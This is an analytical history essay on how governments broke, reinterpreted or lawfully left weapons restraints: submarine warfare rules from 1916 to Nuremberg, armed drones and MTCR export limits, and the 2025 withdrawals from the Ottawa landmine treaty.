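The promise lasted six months, until a German submarine torpedoed the Channel ferry *Sussex* on 24 March 1916 and killed about 50 people. The submarine's commander had mistaken the ferry for a minelayer. On 18 April President Wilson threatened to break off diplomatic relations unless Germany gave up its methods of submarine warfare.

The German foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, replied on 4 May with what became known as the Sussex pledge (full text in *Germany's Response to U.S. Ultimatum Regarding Unrestricted U-Boat Warfare*). Germany promised that its submarines would no longer sink merchant vessels, inside or outside the war zone, "without warning and without saving human lives", unless a ship tried to escape or resisted. The pledge went further than the 1915 promise, which had covered only passenger ships.

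Jagow attached a condition to the pledge. He expected the United States now to insist that Britain observe the prewar rules of international law. If the United States failed, Germany would face "a new situation" and would reserve "complete liberty of decision". The pledge therefore depended on whether Washington could change the policy of Britain, which had promised nothing.

Wilson's government accepted the promise but rejected the condition, replying that responsibility in such matters was "single, not joint, absolute, not relative" (quoted by the history blog Centennial Countdown, 2017). Germany did not answer, and the two governments were left with different versions of the pledge. Britain's blockade continued, so in Germany's version the condition had been unmet from the start, and Germany could declare itself free of the pledge at any time without notice.

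### The navy's arithmetic

The German navy had asked for an unrestricted submarine campaign before the Sussex pledge. Admiral von Holtzendorff, the chief of the naval staff, proposed one in January 1916. *Germany's High Sea Fleet in the World War*, Admiral Scheer's memoir, reproduced by WTJ, sets out the estimates of sinkings behind the proposal. Scheer, who commanded the German fleet from 1916, pressed for the campaign again after the Battle of Jutland, four weeks after the pledge.

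On 3 September 1916 Germany's civilian and military leaders met to consider unrestricted submarine warfare. They postponed the decision because the military situation was unclear, and left the final word to Field Marshal Hindenburg. Officially, the decision depended on whether Washington had persuaded Britain to obey international law, but in Scheer's account the leaders did not discuss this.

Holtzendorff made his case to Hindenburg in a memorandum of 22 December. He estimated that 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain, including 3 million tons of neutral ships. Unrestricted warfare would sink 600,000 tons a month and frighten at least two fifths of the neutral ships into staying away. Submarines that followed the cruiser rules would sink about 400,000 tons a month and would cause no such panic. His percentages can be rebuilt from these figures, in millions of tons over five months:

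| | Unrestricted warfare | Cruiser rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ships sunk | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Neutral ships frightened away | 1.2 | 0 |
| Total loss | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Share of 10.75 million tons | 39% | 19% |

Holtzendorff gave the second share as 18 per cent. He concluded that Britain could not bear a loss of 39 per cent and would make peace within five months, before the next harvest.

Holtzendorff expected more than half of the advantage of unrestricted warfare, 1.2 million tons out of 2.2 million, to come from frightening neutrals. He therefore wanted the campaign to begin at the moment Germany announced it, so that Britain and the neutrals had no time to negotiate. He took the risk of war with the United States seriously, but thought there were too few ships to bring American troops across the Atlantic in large numbers. If the German government expected to win in five months, it had little reason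 to worry about the later consequences of breaking its promise.

In the summary that Scheer reproduces, Holtzendorff discussed grain, freight rates, pit props and panic. He did not argue that British breaches of law had released Germany from its pledge. The blockade mattered to him because he expected the war to end in general exhaustion, "disastrously for us", unless Germany won by the autumn of 1917. The blockade gave Germany a motive to end the war quickly, but it had already done so in May 1916, when Germany made the pledge, so it does not explain the reversal by itself.

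On 9 January 1917 the Kaiser ordered the campaign to begin "on February 1 in full force", and told the navy to keep the preparations secret. Germany informed the United States on 31 January, a few hours before the campaign began. The plan required Germany to withdraw its assurance without warning, and Wilson complained to Congress that it had done so "suddenly and without prior intimation".

Bernstorff, the German ambassador in Washington, justified the change by citing the pledge's condition. He wrote that the "now openly disclosed intentions of the Entente Allies" gave Germany back the freedom of action it had reserved on 4 May. But the Allies published their war aims on 10 January, the day after the Kaiser's order. Scheer gives a different reason, the Allies' refusal of a German peace offer in December. This came before the order and may have helped win over the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg,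 who had resisted the navy. But it cannot explain why the navy had wanted the campaign since January 1916.

The United States broke off relations on 3 February and entered the war in April. Scheer says the sinkings in 1917 far surpassed expectations, but Britain did not make peace.

### The rules of 1930 and 1936

After the war Britain, which depended most on merchant ships, tried to abolish submarines. According to Douglas's *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921*, it offered at the Washington Conference of 1921–22 to scrap its whole submarine fleet of 80,000 tons if the other powers did the same. France, Italy and Japan refused, and France called the submarine an excellent defensive weapon for countries without many battleships.

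The American delegation also refused, although the United States had supported abolishing submarines at the Paris peace conference three years earlier. By then its navy had come to see Japan as the likely enemy. The Assistant Secretary of the Navy, Theodore Roosevelt Jr., wrote that submarines would be most valuable against "the two island empires", Britain and Japan. A committee advising the delegation said that the United States would never undertake unlimited submarine warfare, and also that it needed a large submarine force to protect its interests in the Pacific.

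So the powers kept the weapon and tried to limit how captains used it. The 1922 treaty on submarines and gas, which never took effect, had contained such limits. Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930 restated them as two rules, and Nuremberg.media's *Court Presented With Order Banning U Boats to Save Sunken Ship Crews* (2021) quotes the wording. The first rule required submarines to follow the same law as surface ships in dealing with merchant ships. The second forbade any warship to sink a merchant ship without first putting the passengers, crew and ship's papers "in a place of safety", unless the merchant ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted search. A lifeboat on the open sea did not count as a place of safety.

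Most of the London treaty expired at the end of 1936, but Article 22 had no time limit. The signatories repeated its rules that year in a separate protocol that other states could join, and Germany joined within weeks. Neither text made the promise depend on how an enemy behaved. A government that wanted to escape the rules during a war would have to claim a reprisal, dispute their meaning, or break them.

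The rules gave armed merchant ships the same protection as unarmed ones, so a submarine that surfaced to give warning risked being fired on by a hidden gun. In September 1935 Hyman Rickover, then a junior American naval officer, predicted in an article that governments would ignore the treaty for this reason.

### The American order of 7 December 1941

At 5.52 p.m. Washington time on 7 December 1941, about four and a half hours after the first bombs fell on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, sent the order "Execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". American submarines could now sink any Japanese merchant ship without warning.

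In *Execute Against Japan*, the submarine officer and historian Joel Holwitt (2009) concludes that the decision "was not made on a whim or in reprisal". He sets out his evidence again in a chapter of Elleman and Paine's *Commerce Raiding* (2013). The order still looks like a reaction to the attack on Pearl Harbor, and many people took it as one. Barney Sieglaff, the duty officer on a submarine there, later asked who could have had moral qualms after "a sneak attack".

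The navy's earlier policy had been restrictive. Under War Plan Orange, its main plan for war with Japan, the fleet would win control of the western Pacific and then blockade Japan with surface ships that followed the cruiser rules. The navy's submarine doctrine of April 1939 allowed attacks on convoys and on enemy ships that crews had positively identified as armed, and mentioned unrestricted attacks on commerce only "as a last resort". Some captains believed that the world would hunt them down as pirates if they broke Article 22.

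The change began when planners realised that the United States might have to fight Germany and Japan at once. HistoryNet and a review by Rear Admiral Wisecup (2010), in *Execute Against Japan*, add several dates to those in Holwitt's chapter:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 1940 | In a memorandum known as Plan Dog, Stark proposes to defeat Germany first and meanwhile wear Japan down, chiefly by economic blockade |
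| December 1940 | A new war plan, Rainbow 3, lets fleet commanders close "strategical areas" to merchant ships |
| February 1941 | Stark tells Admiral Hart, who commands the Asiatic Fleet, that Japan's navy will probably control all the shipping within his reach |
| March 1941 | The Naval War College recommends unrestricted warfare; the navy's General Board rejects the idea, but Stark keeps the paper |
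| September 1941 | Stark and his chief planner, Rear Admiral Turner, decide to order it as soon as war breaks out |
| October 1941 | Turner sends an officer to tell Hart to expect the order within a week of the start of hostilities |
| 27 November 1941 | Stark informs Hart that, if war comes, his instructions will include authority for unrestricted warfare |

The early steps are weaker evidence than the later ones. Plan Dog did not mention unrestricted submarine warfare. Holwitt infers it from the strategy, because submarines were the only force that could attack Japan's trade before the United States controlled the western Pacific, and they could not do it safely under the cruiser rules. In his reply of February 1941, Stark left the rule in place but presumed that every Japanese merchant ship was effectively a naval one. By September, in HistoryNet's account, Stark and Turner no longer intended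 to wait for a Japanese violation that would let them call the order retaliation.

The dispatch of 27 November shows that, ten days before Pearl Harbor, Stark had already decided what he would order. The attack determined when he gave the order, because the plan took effect when war began, but he would have given the same order if Japan had instead declared war and landed in the Philippines.

Within minutes of the attack on Pearl Harbor, a Japanese submarine sank the *Cynthia Olson*, an unarmed American merchant ship. Holwitt thinks this would have been enough to legally justify unrestricted warfare as a reprisal, but that officials in Washington probably did not know about it when they issued the order. A government can thus have a valid reason based on a rival's conduct and still act for a different one.

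Holwitt gives German conduct a smaller role. He argues that Germany had made the practice seem permissible by sinking ships without warning in the Atlantic, but that the strategic situation of 1941 made it seem necessary. In 1961 the diplomatic historian Samuel Flagg Bemis had similarly described the American motives as "coolly, studiously strategic". *Execute Against Japan* (2016), Jason Morgan's review of Holwitt's book, quotes Bemis.

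### What other historians dispute

Historians have mostly accepted Holwitt's dates but disagree about who knew of the plan. Holwitt found no document showing that Stark or Turner had discussed the order with Roosevelt or the Secretary of the Navy, and concludes that the officers made policy that belonged to civilians. Wisecup agrees that no such document seems to exist, and adds that Stark did not ask the State Department because he knew it would never consent. HistoryNet's reviewer accepts the gap in the records but thinks an unrecorded conversation is quite possible, because Roosevelt received information about even minor naval matters and liked to be able to deny involvement.

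The same reviewer rejects Holwitt's claim that Hart issued his own order more than three hours before Stark's. The reviewer checked the message form and the Asiatic Fleet's war diary and found that Hart sent his order after Stark's had arrived. If so, Hart did not act ahead of Washington, but this does not affect the evidence that Stark had planned the change. Morgan mainly complains that the book has too little about the politicians, and he wants a more sceptical account of Roosevelt's aims.

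Before the war, American presidents and diplomats repeatedly condemned unrestricted submarine warfare in public. If Roosevelt did not know that his navy was planning to wage it, those statements may have been sincere. An outsider trying to predict American conduct would have learned more from the navy's war plans than from the president's speeches.

### A war without a stated limit

The navy never formally withdrew its old rules. The first submarine to leave Pearl Harbor on patrol carried written authority to wage unrestricted warfare, in case anyone questioned whether that was legal. The legal instructions that the navy reissued in April 1944 still required submarines to obey Article 22, which they had been ignoring for more than two years.

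The navy did not replace the old limit with a new one. Slade Cutter, a submarine commander who had sunk three fishing boats in three days and found it sickening, asked Vice Admiral Lockwood, the commander of the Pacific Fleet's submarines, what to do about such boats. Lockwood told him to let his conscience be his guide. The navy also never censured Dudley Morton, one of its most successful captains, for ordering his crew in January 1943 to fire on the survivors of a transport ship, the *Buyo Maru*, and on their lifeboats. Morton believed they were Japanese troops who would otherwise return to the fighting, but many were Indian prisoners of war. The sinking and its aftermath killed 195 Indians and 87 Japanese, though not all of them died from the gunfire.

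By the end of the war American submarines had sunk 1,113 Japanese merchant ships, totalling about 4.8 million tons. Japan had begun the war with 6.3 million tons of merchant shipping. The campaign cut off Japan's oil and much of its food, and an unknown number of soldiers and civilians starved.

### Dönitz at Nuremberg

The Allies tried Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's U-boats and later its whole navy, at Nuremberg in 1945 and 1946. The charges included waging unrestricted submarine warfare contrary to the 1936 Protocol. The prosecution argued that the U-boats had attacked all merchant shipping from 3 September 1939, and that Germany had disguised this with "hypocritical references" to Allied violations, in the wording of the judgment reproduced on the French history site PHDN.

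Dönitz answered that Germany had begun the war under a code taken almost word for word from the Protocol, and had loosened it in response to British conduct. The tribunal's account of the orders partly supports him. Britain armed its merchant ships, told them to report submarines by radio, and announced on 1 October 1939 that it had ordered them to ram U-boats if possible. On 17 October Dönitz ordered attacks without warning on all enemy merchant ships. The British measures came before this order and had made merchant ships a real danger to a surfaced submarine.

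The same explanation does not cover neutral ships. On 18 January 1940 the German command allowed U-boats to sink ships without warning in coastal waters where Germany could pretend that mines had sunk them. It exempted American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ships, which belonged to countries that Germany did not want as enemies. If Germany had believed that British conduct justified the attacks, it would have had less reason to disguise them.

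Dönitz's lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, sent written questions to Admiral Chester Nimitz, the wartime commander of the US Pacific Fleet. According to Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz*, he wanted to show that the American navy had read the London rules the same way as the German navy, and that German conduct was therefore legal. Nimitz answered that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war, and that American submarines generally did not rescue enemy survivors when this would put the submarine at undue extra risk. He justified the order for unrestricted warfare by Japan's attacks that day on American bases and ships, but the dispatch of 27 November 1941 shows that the navy had settled on the order before those attacks.

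The tribunal declined to hold Dönitz guilty for attacks on armed British merchant ships. It found that his order to sink neutral ships without warning in declared zones violated the Protocol. It reasoned that governments knew both sides had used such zones in the previous war when they wrote the rules of 1922, 1930 and 1936, and had made no exception for them. It also found that his orders against rescuing survivors violated the Protocol. The defence argued that rescue was too dangerous, but the judges replied that a commander who could not rescue survivors had to let the merchant ship pass. They did not find it proved that Dönitz had deliberately ordered the killing of survivors, though they censured two of his orders as ambiguous.

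The judges then considered Allied conduct, citing Nimitz's answers and a British Admiralty order of 8 May 1940 to sink all vessels in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. Copies of the judgment differ on whether the order was to sink them "on sight" or "at night". The judges wrote that, in view of these facts, Dönitz's sentence "is not assessed on the ground of his breaches" of the law of submarine warfare. He received ten years in prison on other grounds, including waging aggressive war.

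The tribunal held that Dönitz had broken the law but declined to punish him for it. This was not an acquittal, though people sometimes describe it as one. The judges considered Allied conduct in sentencing but left the rule unchanged. Kranzbühler had asked them to go further and accept that the practice of both navies had changed what the Protocol meant.

Nimitz said during the trial that the United States would probably wage unrestricted submarine warfare in future wars. The Protocol remains in force, and the San Remo Manual on the law of naval warfare, written by lawyers and naval experts in 1994, still treats it as binding. The manual also lists merchant ships that a navy may attack without following the cruiser rules, including those that sail in enemy convoys or carry enough weapons to damage a submarine.

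## Criticism, delay and reinterpretation: armed drones

A crew on the ground flies an armed drone by remote control and, with the larger models, can watch an area for a day or more before firing a missile. No major power formally renounced these aircraft, so they fit the pattern of promise and reversal only in part. The United States condemned Israel for killing selected enemies, then adopted the practice with drones. Germany acquired a drone that could carry missiles but put off buying the missiles for years. The only pledge of restraint among these cases was an agreement between the United States and other governments to export large drones only rarely, which the United States later reinterpreted. All these drones had human operators, unlike the autonomous weapons covered by newer pledges.

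### American objections to targeted killing

A targeted killing is a government's deliberate killing of a particular person who is not in its custody. After the second Palestinian uprising began in 2000, Israeli forces killed dozens of members of Palestinian armed groups in this way, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists.

American officials repeatedly objected to Israel's targeted killings in 2001. After Israeli helicopters attacked a Gaza security officer's car in February, the State Department's spokesman, Richard Boucher, mentioned targeted killings in the same sentence as Palestinian mortar fire, according to MERIP's *Israel, the US and Targeted Killings* (2003). On 3 July he said, "We think this policy is not right and we've said that many times," in a briefing quoted in Al Bawaba's *US Reiterates Opposition to 'Targeted Killings' by Israel* (2001).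 He condemned the practice again on 1 August, after an Israeli air strike killed eight people in Nablus (VOA, *White House Condemns Israel's 'Targeted Killings'*, 2001). The administration objected again on 27 August, two weeks before the attacks of 11 September.

These objections were mostly political. A State Department official wrote to ADC, an Arab-American civil rights group, that the killings "inflame an already volatile situation" and make it harder to restore calm. Israel National News reported that Boucher called the practice wrong but stressed that there had been no "legal determination" that Israel was misusing American-supplied equipment. In July the American ambassador to Israel, Martin Indyk, went further and called the killings extrajudicial.

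None of this was a promise about American conduct. The closest thing to one was a presidential order, issued in 1976 and kept by later presidents, that forbade government employees to take part in assassination.

On 12 September 2001 Secretary of State Colin Powell said, "If you are able to stop terrorist attacks, you should stop terrorist attacks." Within a week Congress had authorised force against those responsible for the 11 September attacks, and American drones were soon firing missiles at suspected members of al-Qaeda. By early 2006 the Los Angeles Times had confirmed at least 19 such strikes.

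The ban on assassination stayed in force, but government lawyers argued that it did not cover the strikes. In a March 2010 speech, Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, said that the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, the Taliban and associated forces, and also had a right to defend itself against them. In an armed conflict, a state may kill enemy fighters without trying them first, and may target a particular commander. Koh argued that a strike complying with the laws of war was therefore not an assassination. This argument depends on the claim of armed conflict. If a suspect in Yemen is outside any armed conflict, the rules for police apply, and they allow killing only as a last resort against an immediate threat.

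Israel had defended its own killings in similar terms, as "active self-defense" that stopped attacks still being planned. But when Israel resumed the killings that autumn, the State Department resumed its criticism, as JTA's *U.S. Govt Called Hypocritical for Blasting Israel's War on Terror* reported. Boucher attributed the different treatment to "the prospects of peace and the prospects of negotiation" between Israelis and Palestinians. Middle East Forum's *US to Israel*, an opinion article, quotes his explanation and rejects it. The criticism had softened by April 2004, when Israel killed the Hamas leader Abdel Aziz Rantisi. American officials worried about the political fallout but acknowledged Israel's right to self-defence, according to VOA.

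The United States said it changed its position because of an attack by an armed group that had no drones, so rival use was not the stated reason. The attack does look like the real cause, though work on the weapon had started earlier. The air force had tested a Predator drone armed with missiles in early 2001, and on 4 September cabinet officials discussed using one against Osama bin Laden, according to the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report. The navy had also decided on its 1941 submarine order before the attack that officials gave as the reason, but in September 2001 officials were still arguing about the drone.

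### Germany's postponed decision

The German air force flew unarmed Heron 1 reconnaissance drones in Afghanistan from 2010 and in Mali from 2016. In 2014 the defence committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, held a hearing on whether Germany should have armed drones. Only the Greens and the Left opposed the idea at first. In 2018 the governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats arranged to obtain five Heron TPs, a larger Israeli model that can carry missiles, and the type of missile was settled that year. But their coalition agreement of March 2018 left the decision on arming the drones to the Bundestag, after a detailed legal and ethical assessment. The agreement was a promise about procedure, and Germany never undertook to keep its drones unarmed for good.

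The defence ministry held its hearings in 2020. Supporters wanted armed drones to patrol over German camps and escort convoys. André Wüstner, who chaired the armed forces association, said that Heron crews watching an attack on their comrades were "condemned to be observers". Critics answered that no German soldier had died from hostile action since 2014, and feared that Germany would drift into targeted killing as the United States had. Two Bundestag committees were due to vote on arming the Heron TP at the end of the year, but could not because the finance ministry, under the Social Democrat Olaf Scholz, did not forward the defence ministry's application to them.

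After the federal election in September 2021, the Social Democrats formed a new coalition with the Greens and the Free Democrats. The three parties presented their agreement on 24 November. In the English version quoted in Overt Defense's *German Coalition Deal Greenlights Armed Drones, Tornado Replacement*, they "will therefore allow the arming of Bundeswehr drones in this legislative period". They said this would protect soldiers on missions abroad, and they ruled out extra-legal killings.

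Russia invaded Ukraine three months later. On 27 February 2022 Scholz, now chancellor, told the Bundestag that the invasion was a turning point for German security, and listed the armed Heron among the purchases his government would push ahead with. In April the committees approved €152 million for 140 missiles, 60 of them for training.

The Social Democrats had accepted armed drones before the invasion, so it can't explain their change of position. It may have hurried the vote and quietened the remaining opponents, but the coalition had until 2025 to keep its promise and might well have acted as quickly anyway. The purchase also had little to do with Russia. The Heron TP lacked permission to fly in German airspace, so the air force kept its aircraft at a base in Israel and planned to send them on missions abroad from there. The draft rules required a separate Bundestag resolution before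 armed drones could fly on any mission, placed the crews in the area of operations, and prohibited targeted killing as a matter of principle. Germany gave up its restraint on armed drones but wrote a narrower limit against targeted killing, the American practice that critics had feared.

### The missile regime and its thresholds

American drone exports did come under a formal limit. In April 1987 the United States and six other governments announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement to restrict exports of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. Members later extended it to missiles that could deliver chemical or biological weapons. The regime now has 35 members, and each applies the rules through its own export laws.

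The regime's strictest rules cover Category I, which includes any complete rocket or unmanned aircraft able to carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. A Pentagon working group proposed both numbers in June 1983, according to an account quoted in Tom Karako's CSIS paper *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*. The payload figure drew on an estimate by an expert at an American nuclear weapons laboratory that the lightest warhead a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kilograms. The range was based on Korea, the most compact theatre the group considered, where a missile based well behind the front would need to fly about 300 kilometres to reach targets deep on the other side.

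Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, members apply a "strong presumption to deny" exports of Category I items, authorise them "only on rare occasions", and may never export factories for making them. Members have much more freedom to approve sales of the less sensitive items in Category II. A drone that meets both thresholds is in Category I even if it carries only cameras, while aircraft with a pilot on board are outside the regime. The guidelines leave each export decision to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government.

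The Obama administration reaffirmed this limit in February 2015. The State Department's *U.S. Export Policy for Military Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015) kept the strong presumption of denial and also required buyers to agree to use armed drones only where international law allowed force and never for unlawful violence against their own people. The United States sold Category I drones to very few countries. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) lists Britain, France, Germany and Italy, all members of the regime.

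### The changes of 2020 and 2025

From 2017 the United States asked its partners to relax the rules for drones. In March 2018 it proposed moving those with a maximum speed below 800 kilometres per hour, other than cruise missiles, into Category II. The regime works by consensus, and after more than two years some members still refused. On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would apply the change on its own, to a "carefully selected subset" of the slower drones. This was a reinterpretation in the strict sense. The State Department's spokesperson, Morgan Ortagus (2020), called the United States "a committed member of the MTCR" in the same statement, *Trump Administration Approves Updated Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Export Policy*.

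Christopher Ford, the State Department official responsible for the policy, defended it in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020). He argued that a government may overcome the presumption against an export when it has good reason, just as a court may convict a defendant it presumed innocent when the evidence shows guilt. Members had come to treat the presumption as a flat ban, which Ford called a category mistake.

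The comparison with a court does not quite work, because a court decides whether the presumption of innocence has been overcome for one defendant at a time, while the 2020 policy treated the presumption of denial as overcome in advance for a whole class of aircraft. Ford replied to this kind of worry that officials would still judge every sale on its merits, with no presumption in favour of approval. That is true, but the strong presumption of denial was meant to make officials start from refusal, and for slower drones they no longer had to.

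His case on substance was better. A slow drone is a poor way to deliver a nuclear weapon, and the 1987 thresholds covered aircraft their drafters never had in mind. RAND studies in 2014 and 2018 also played down the risk that buyers would convert drones into cruise missiles, though other specialists had warned of it for decades.

On 15 September 2025 the second Trump administration went further, announcing that it would review requests for drones much as it reviews requests for fighter aircraft. Stone and Catchpole (2025), in *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports*, reported for Reuters that this lets the United States "sidestep" the regime. The State Department again described the MTCR as an important part of national security policy. The new reading is harder to reconcile with the text than the 2020 one, because Category I names reconnaissance drones explicitly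 and the regime exempts only aircraft with a pilot on board. Germany in 1915 could at least point to the word "projectiles". Washington's best textual argument is the clause on sovereign judgement, which would excuse almost any export.

The MTCR has never restricted the F-16, which is odd because the F-16 flies faster than a Reaper, the best-known American armed drone, and can carry a nuclear bomb. Karako traces this to Washington's choice in the early 1980s to treat missiles like the nuclear weapons they might carry while still treating fighter aircraft as ordinary arms.

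### Rival sellers as the reason

American officials justified both changes by pointing to other exporters. In 2020 R. Clarke Cooper, an assistant secretary of state, cited the spread of the technology, "particularly by China". In 2025 an unnamed official told Reuters that under the new policy the country would become "the premier drone provider" and stop "ceding that space to Turkey and China" (quoted in Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). The rivals were competing for customers and the harm was lost sales and influence, and no one argued that American forces were short of drones.

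There is good evidence that refused buyers went elsewhere. According to the Washington Institute's *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality*, by two former Pentagon officials, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Iraq have all bought Chinese drones, and some have worked with China on manufacturing them. Karako adds that American refusals helped build up drone and missile industries in Turkey, South Korea and Israel, and that Chinese drones come without the American restrictions on use. He thinks the regime worked when the West dominated the technology and members could enforce a "no undercut" rule, under which none of them sold what another had refused to sell. The rule does not bind sellers outside the group, and China is not a member, although it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines.

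Arms-control specialists objected on several grounds in 2020. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) quotes Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, as saying that the decision "allows others to ignore international restraints". She also doubted that it would win customers, because the market was moving towards smaller drones that Category I had never covered. Turkey's exports support her point. The Bayraktar TB2, the drone that made Turkey known as an exporter, carries about 150 kilograms, far below the threshold. American companies could have sold a drone of that size without facing the strong presumption of denial. Turkey has also belonged to the regime since 1997, so it did not win those sales by staying outside the rules. The claim about rivals fits China much better than Turkey.

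Senator Bob Menendez objected that the United States would now arm governments that abuse human rights. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, which stood to gain from the change, had bombed civilian targets in Yemen. One reply is that these governments would buy from China anyway, and both did. Refusing to sell to them therefore would not deny them drones, but it could still serve to keep American weapons out of unlawful strikes.

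Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in February 2018 that an exception for drones could make it easier to justify one for conventionally armed missiles. Later events partly support his warning. In January 2025 the Biden administration gave officials more discretion to approve Category I exports, including missiles, to certain partners, although it kept the strong presumption of denial. Karako welcomed the September decision but called it "wholly insufficient". He wants a presumption in favour of selling missiles to close allies, with strict controls kept against rivals such as China.

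### What the United States has sold since

Sales changed more slowly than the rules did. In November 2020, four months after the first reinterpretation, the administration put forward a $600 million sale of four unarmed but weapons-ready MQ-9B drones, a newer relative of the Reaper, to Taiwan and a $2.9 billion drone sale to the Emirates, according to Israel Hayom's *Trump administration advances $2.9B drone sale to UAE* (2020). The Emirati deal got caught up in a dispute over F-35 fighters and was still stalled in March 2025, when Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the manufacturer, General Atomics, expected it to move forward. That same month the State Department approved a possible $1.96 billion sale of MQ-9Bs to Qatar, six months before it began to treat drones like fighters. The old reading was evidently not the only obstacle to the Emirati sale, and it did not prevent approval of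 the Qatari one.

Other obstacles are unrelated to the MTCR. Congress can review and block large sales. Washington also withheld large drones from Ukraine for fear that Russia would capture the technology, even while preparing to consider a Saudi request for more than 100 MQ-9s.

Sales have nevertheless grown. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, the State Department approved more than $8 billion in arms for the Emirates, including drones whose type AP (2026) did not specify. By July, signed deals for the MQ-9B had reached $12 billion, according to Shephard's *How the evolving MQ-9B is opening new markets for GA-ASI*. That total covers the aircraft's whole sales history, so it can't show how much the policy changes added.

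The government has since loosened the rules for smaller drones too. The Commerce Department eased controls on civil models in January 2026 and issued a broader rule in August. Exporters can now send drones that fly for less than three hours and under 300 kilometres to most countries without a licence, unless the drones carry certain sensitive cameras, lasers or navigation equipment. The old flight-time limit was 30 minutes. The law firm Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs* notes that the department kept its missile-technology controls on drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. In the same week, the White House announced a tariff of up to 100 per cent on imported drones, which strongly suggests that it wanted to protect American manufacturers as well as help allies.

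The State Department still licenses exports of military drones, and backlogs and notices to Congress still delay those licences, according to CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026). The September 2025 decision is only a policy, so a later administration could withdraw it as easily as this one adopted it. Senators from both parties introduced the LEAD Act in July 2025, and one of its sponsors, Tom Cotton, has urged Congress to pass it to make the change permanent.

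## Lawful withdrawal: landmines

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines, so that they could have these weapons again. They withdrew lawfully, giving six months' notice in the summer of 2025, and all five were out by 20 February 2026. All of them cited Russia, which had never joined the treaty and had mined large parts of Ukraine. The United States, by contrast, stayed in the Missile Technology Control Regime when it loosened its limits on drone exports.

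### An unconditional promise

The Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Convention, bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person touches them or comes close, but not mines designed to destroy vehicles. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it in Ottawa. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, had moved the negotiations out of UN talks in which any state could block a ban. Members undertake "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer these mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all.

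Members' obligations under the Mine Ban Treaty do not depend on what an enemy does. Unlike the 1899 gas declaration, it has no clause that releases members when an outside state joins a war, and unlike the Geneva Protocol, it allows no reservations.

To withdraw under Article 20, a member must notify the UN Secretary-General and give "a full explanation of the reasons". The withdrawal takes effect six months later, but if the country is then engaged in an armed conflict, it remains bound until the conflict ends.

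This bar also gives a government that expects war a reason to leave the treaty before the fighting starts. A member that waits until it is invaded to give notice cannot lawfully lay mines until the war ends, rather than after the usual six months. A brief from ICDS, a defence research institute in Tallinn, concludes that the five countries, having seen Ukraine's difficulties, wanted to leave while they still lawfully could.

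### Five exits and the reasons for them

The defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended withdrawing from the antipersonnel landmine treaty in a joint statement on 18 March 2025. ABC News' *Poland and Baltic states recommend leaving antipersonnel land mine treaty* quotes them as saying that security on NATO's eastern flank had "fundamentally deteriorated" since their countries joined. They added that their countries "can use every necessary measure to defend our territory and freedom". Finland's prime minister made a similar announcement in April. Latvia's parliament was the first to vote to leave, in mid-April, according to Counter-IED Report's *Campaigners sound alarm as European nations move to exit landmine ban*.

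The three Baltic states notified the UN on 27 June that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, followed by Finland in July and Poland on 20 August. The withdrawals took effect in December, January and February respectively. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of departures from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Estonia told the UN that its decision was "prompted by the Russian Federation's ongoing war of aggression against Ukraine".

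A government that points to Russia in this way could mean that Russia uses mines, which is a rival-use reason. It could also mean that Russia is more likely to attack, or that the government's own army should have every available weapon, and neither of these is a rival-use reason.

Russia's use of mines does not explain the timing of the withdrawals well. Russia had not joined the treaty and holds the world's largest stock of anti-personnel mines, so its neighbours knew when they joined that they were giving up a weapon it kept. Ukraine's foreign ministry dates extensive Russian use of the mines to 2014. Finland nevertheless finished destroying its stock of one million in 2015, and Poland destroyed more than a million in 2016, according to Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). The passages quoted from the joint statement and from Estonia's notice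 don't mention mines laid by Russia.

The general threat explains the withdrawals better. It grew sharply in 2022, and it is the reason the ministers and Estonia gave. The wish for flexibility was surely real, but it can't explain the timing, since armies would nearly always like more options. Russian mines may still have mattered indirectly, by showing that the weapon worked. In 2023 they helped to stop a Ukrainian offensive, and the five countries began to leave the treaty less than two years later.

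### Norway, which stayed

Six NATO countries have a land border with Russia, counting Poland and Lithuania, which border the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. Norway is still in the treaty, and the other five are the only countries that have left. The treaty had 166 members in the summer of 2025. Lebanon has joined since, and the five departures bring the total to 162, the number given in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

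Norway has also continued to fund the treaty's work. In August 2026 it committed 580 million kroner to protecting people from mines and explosive remnants of war, partly to strengthen the treaty, according to Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations*.

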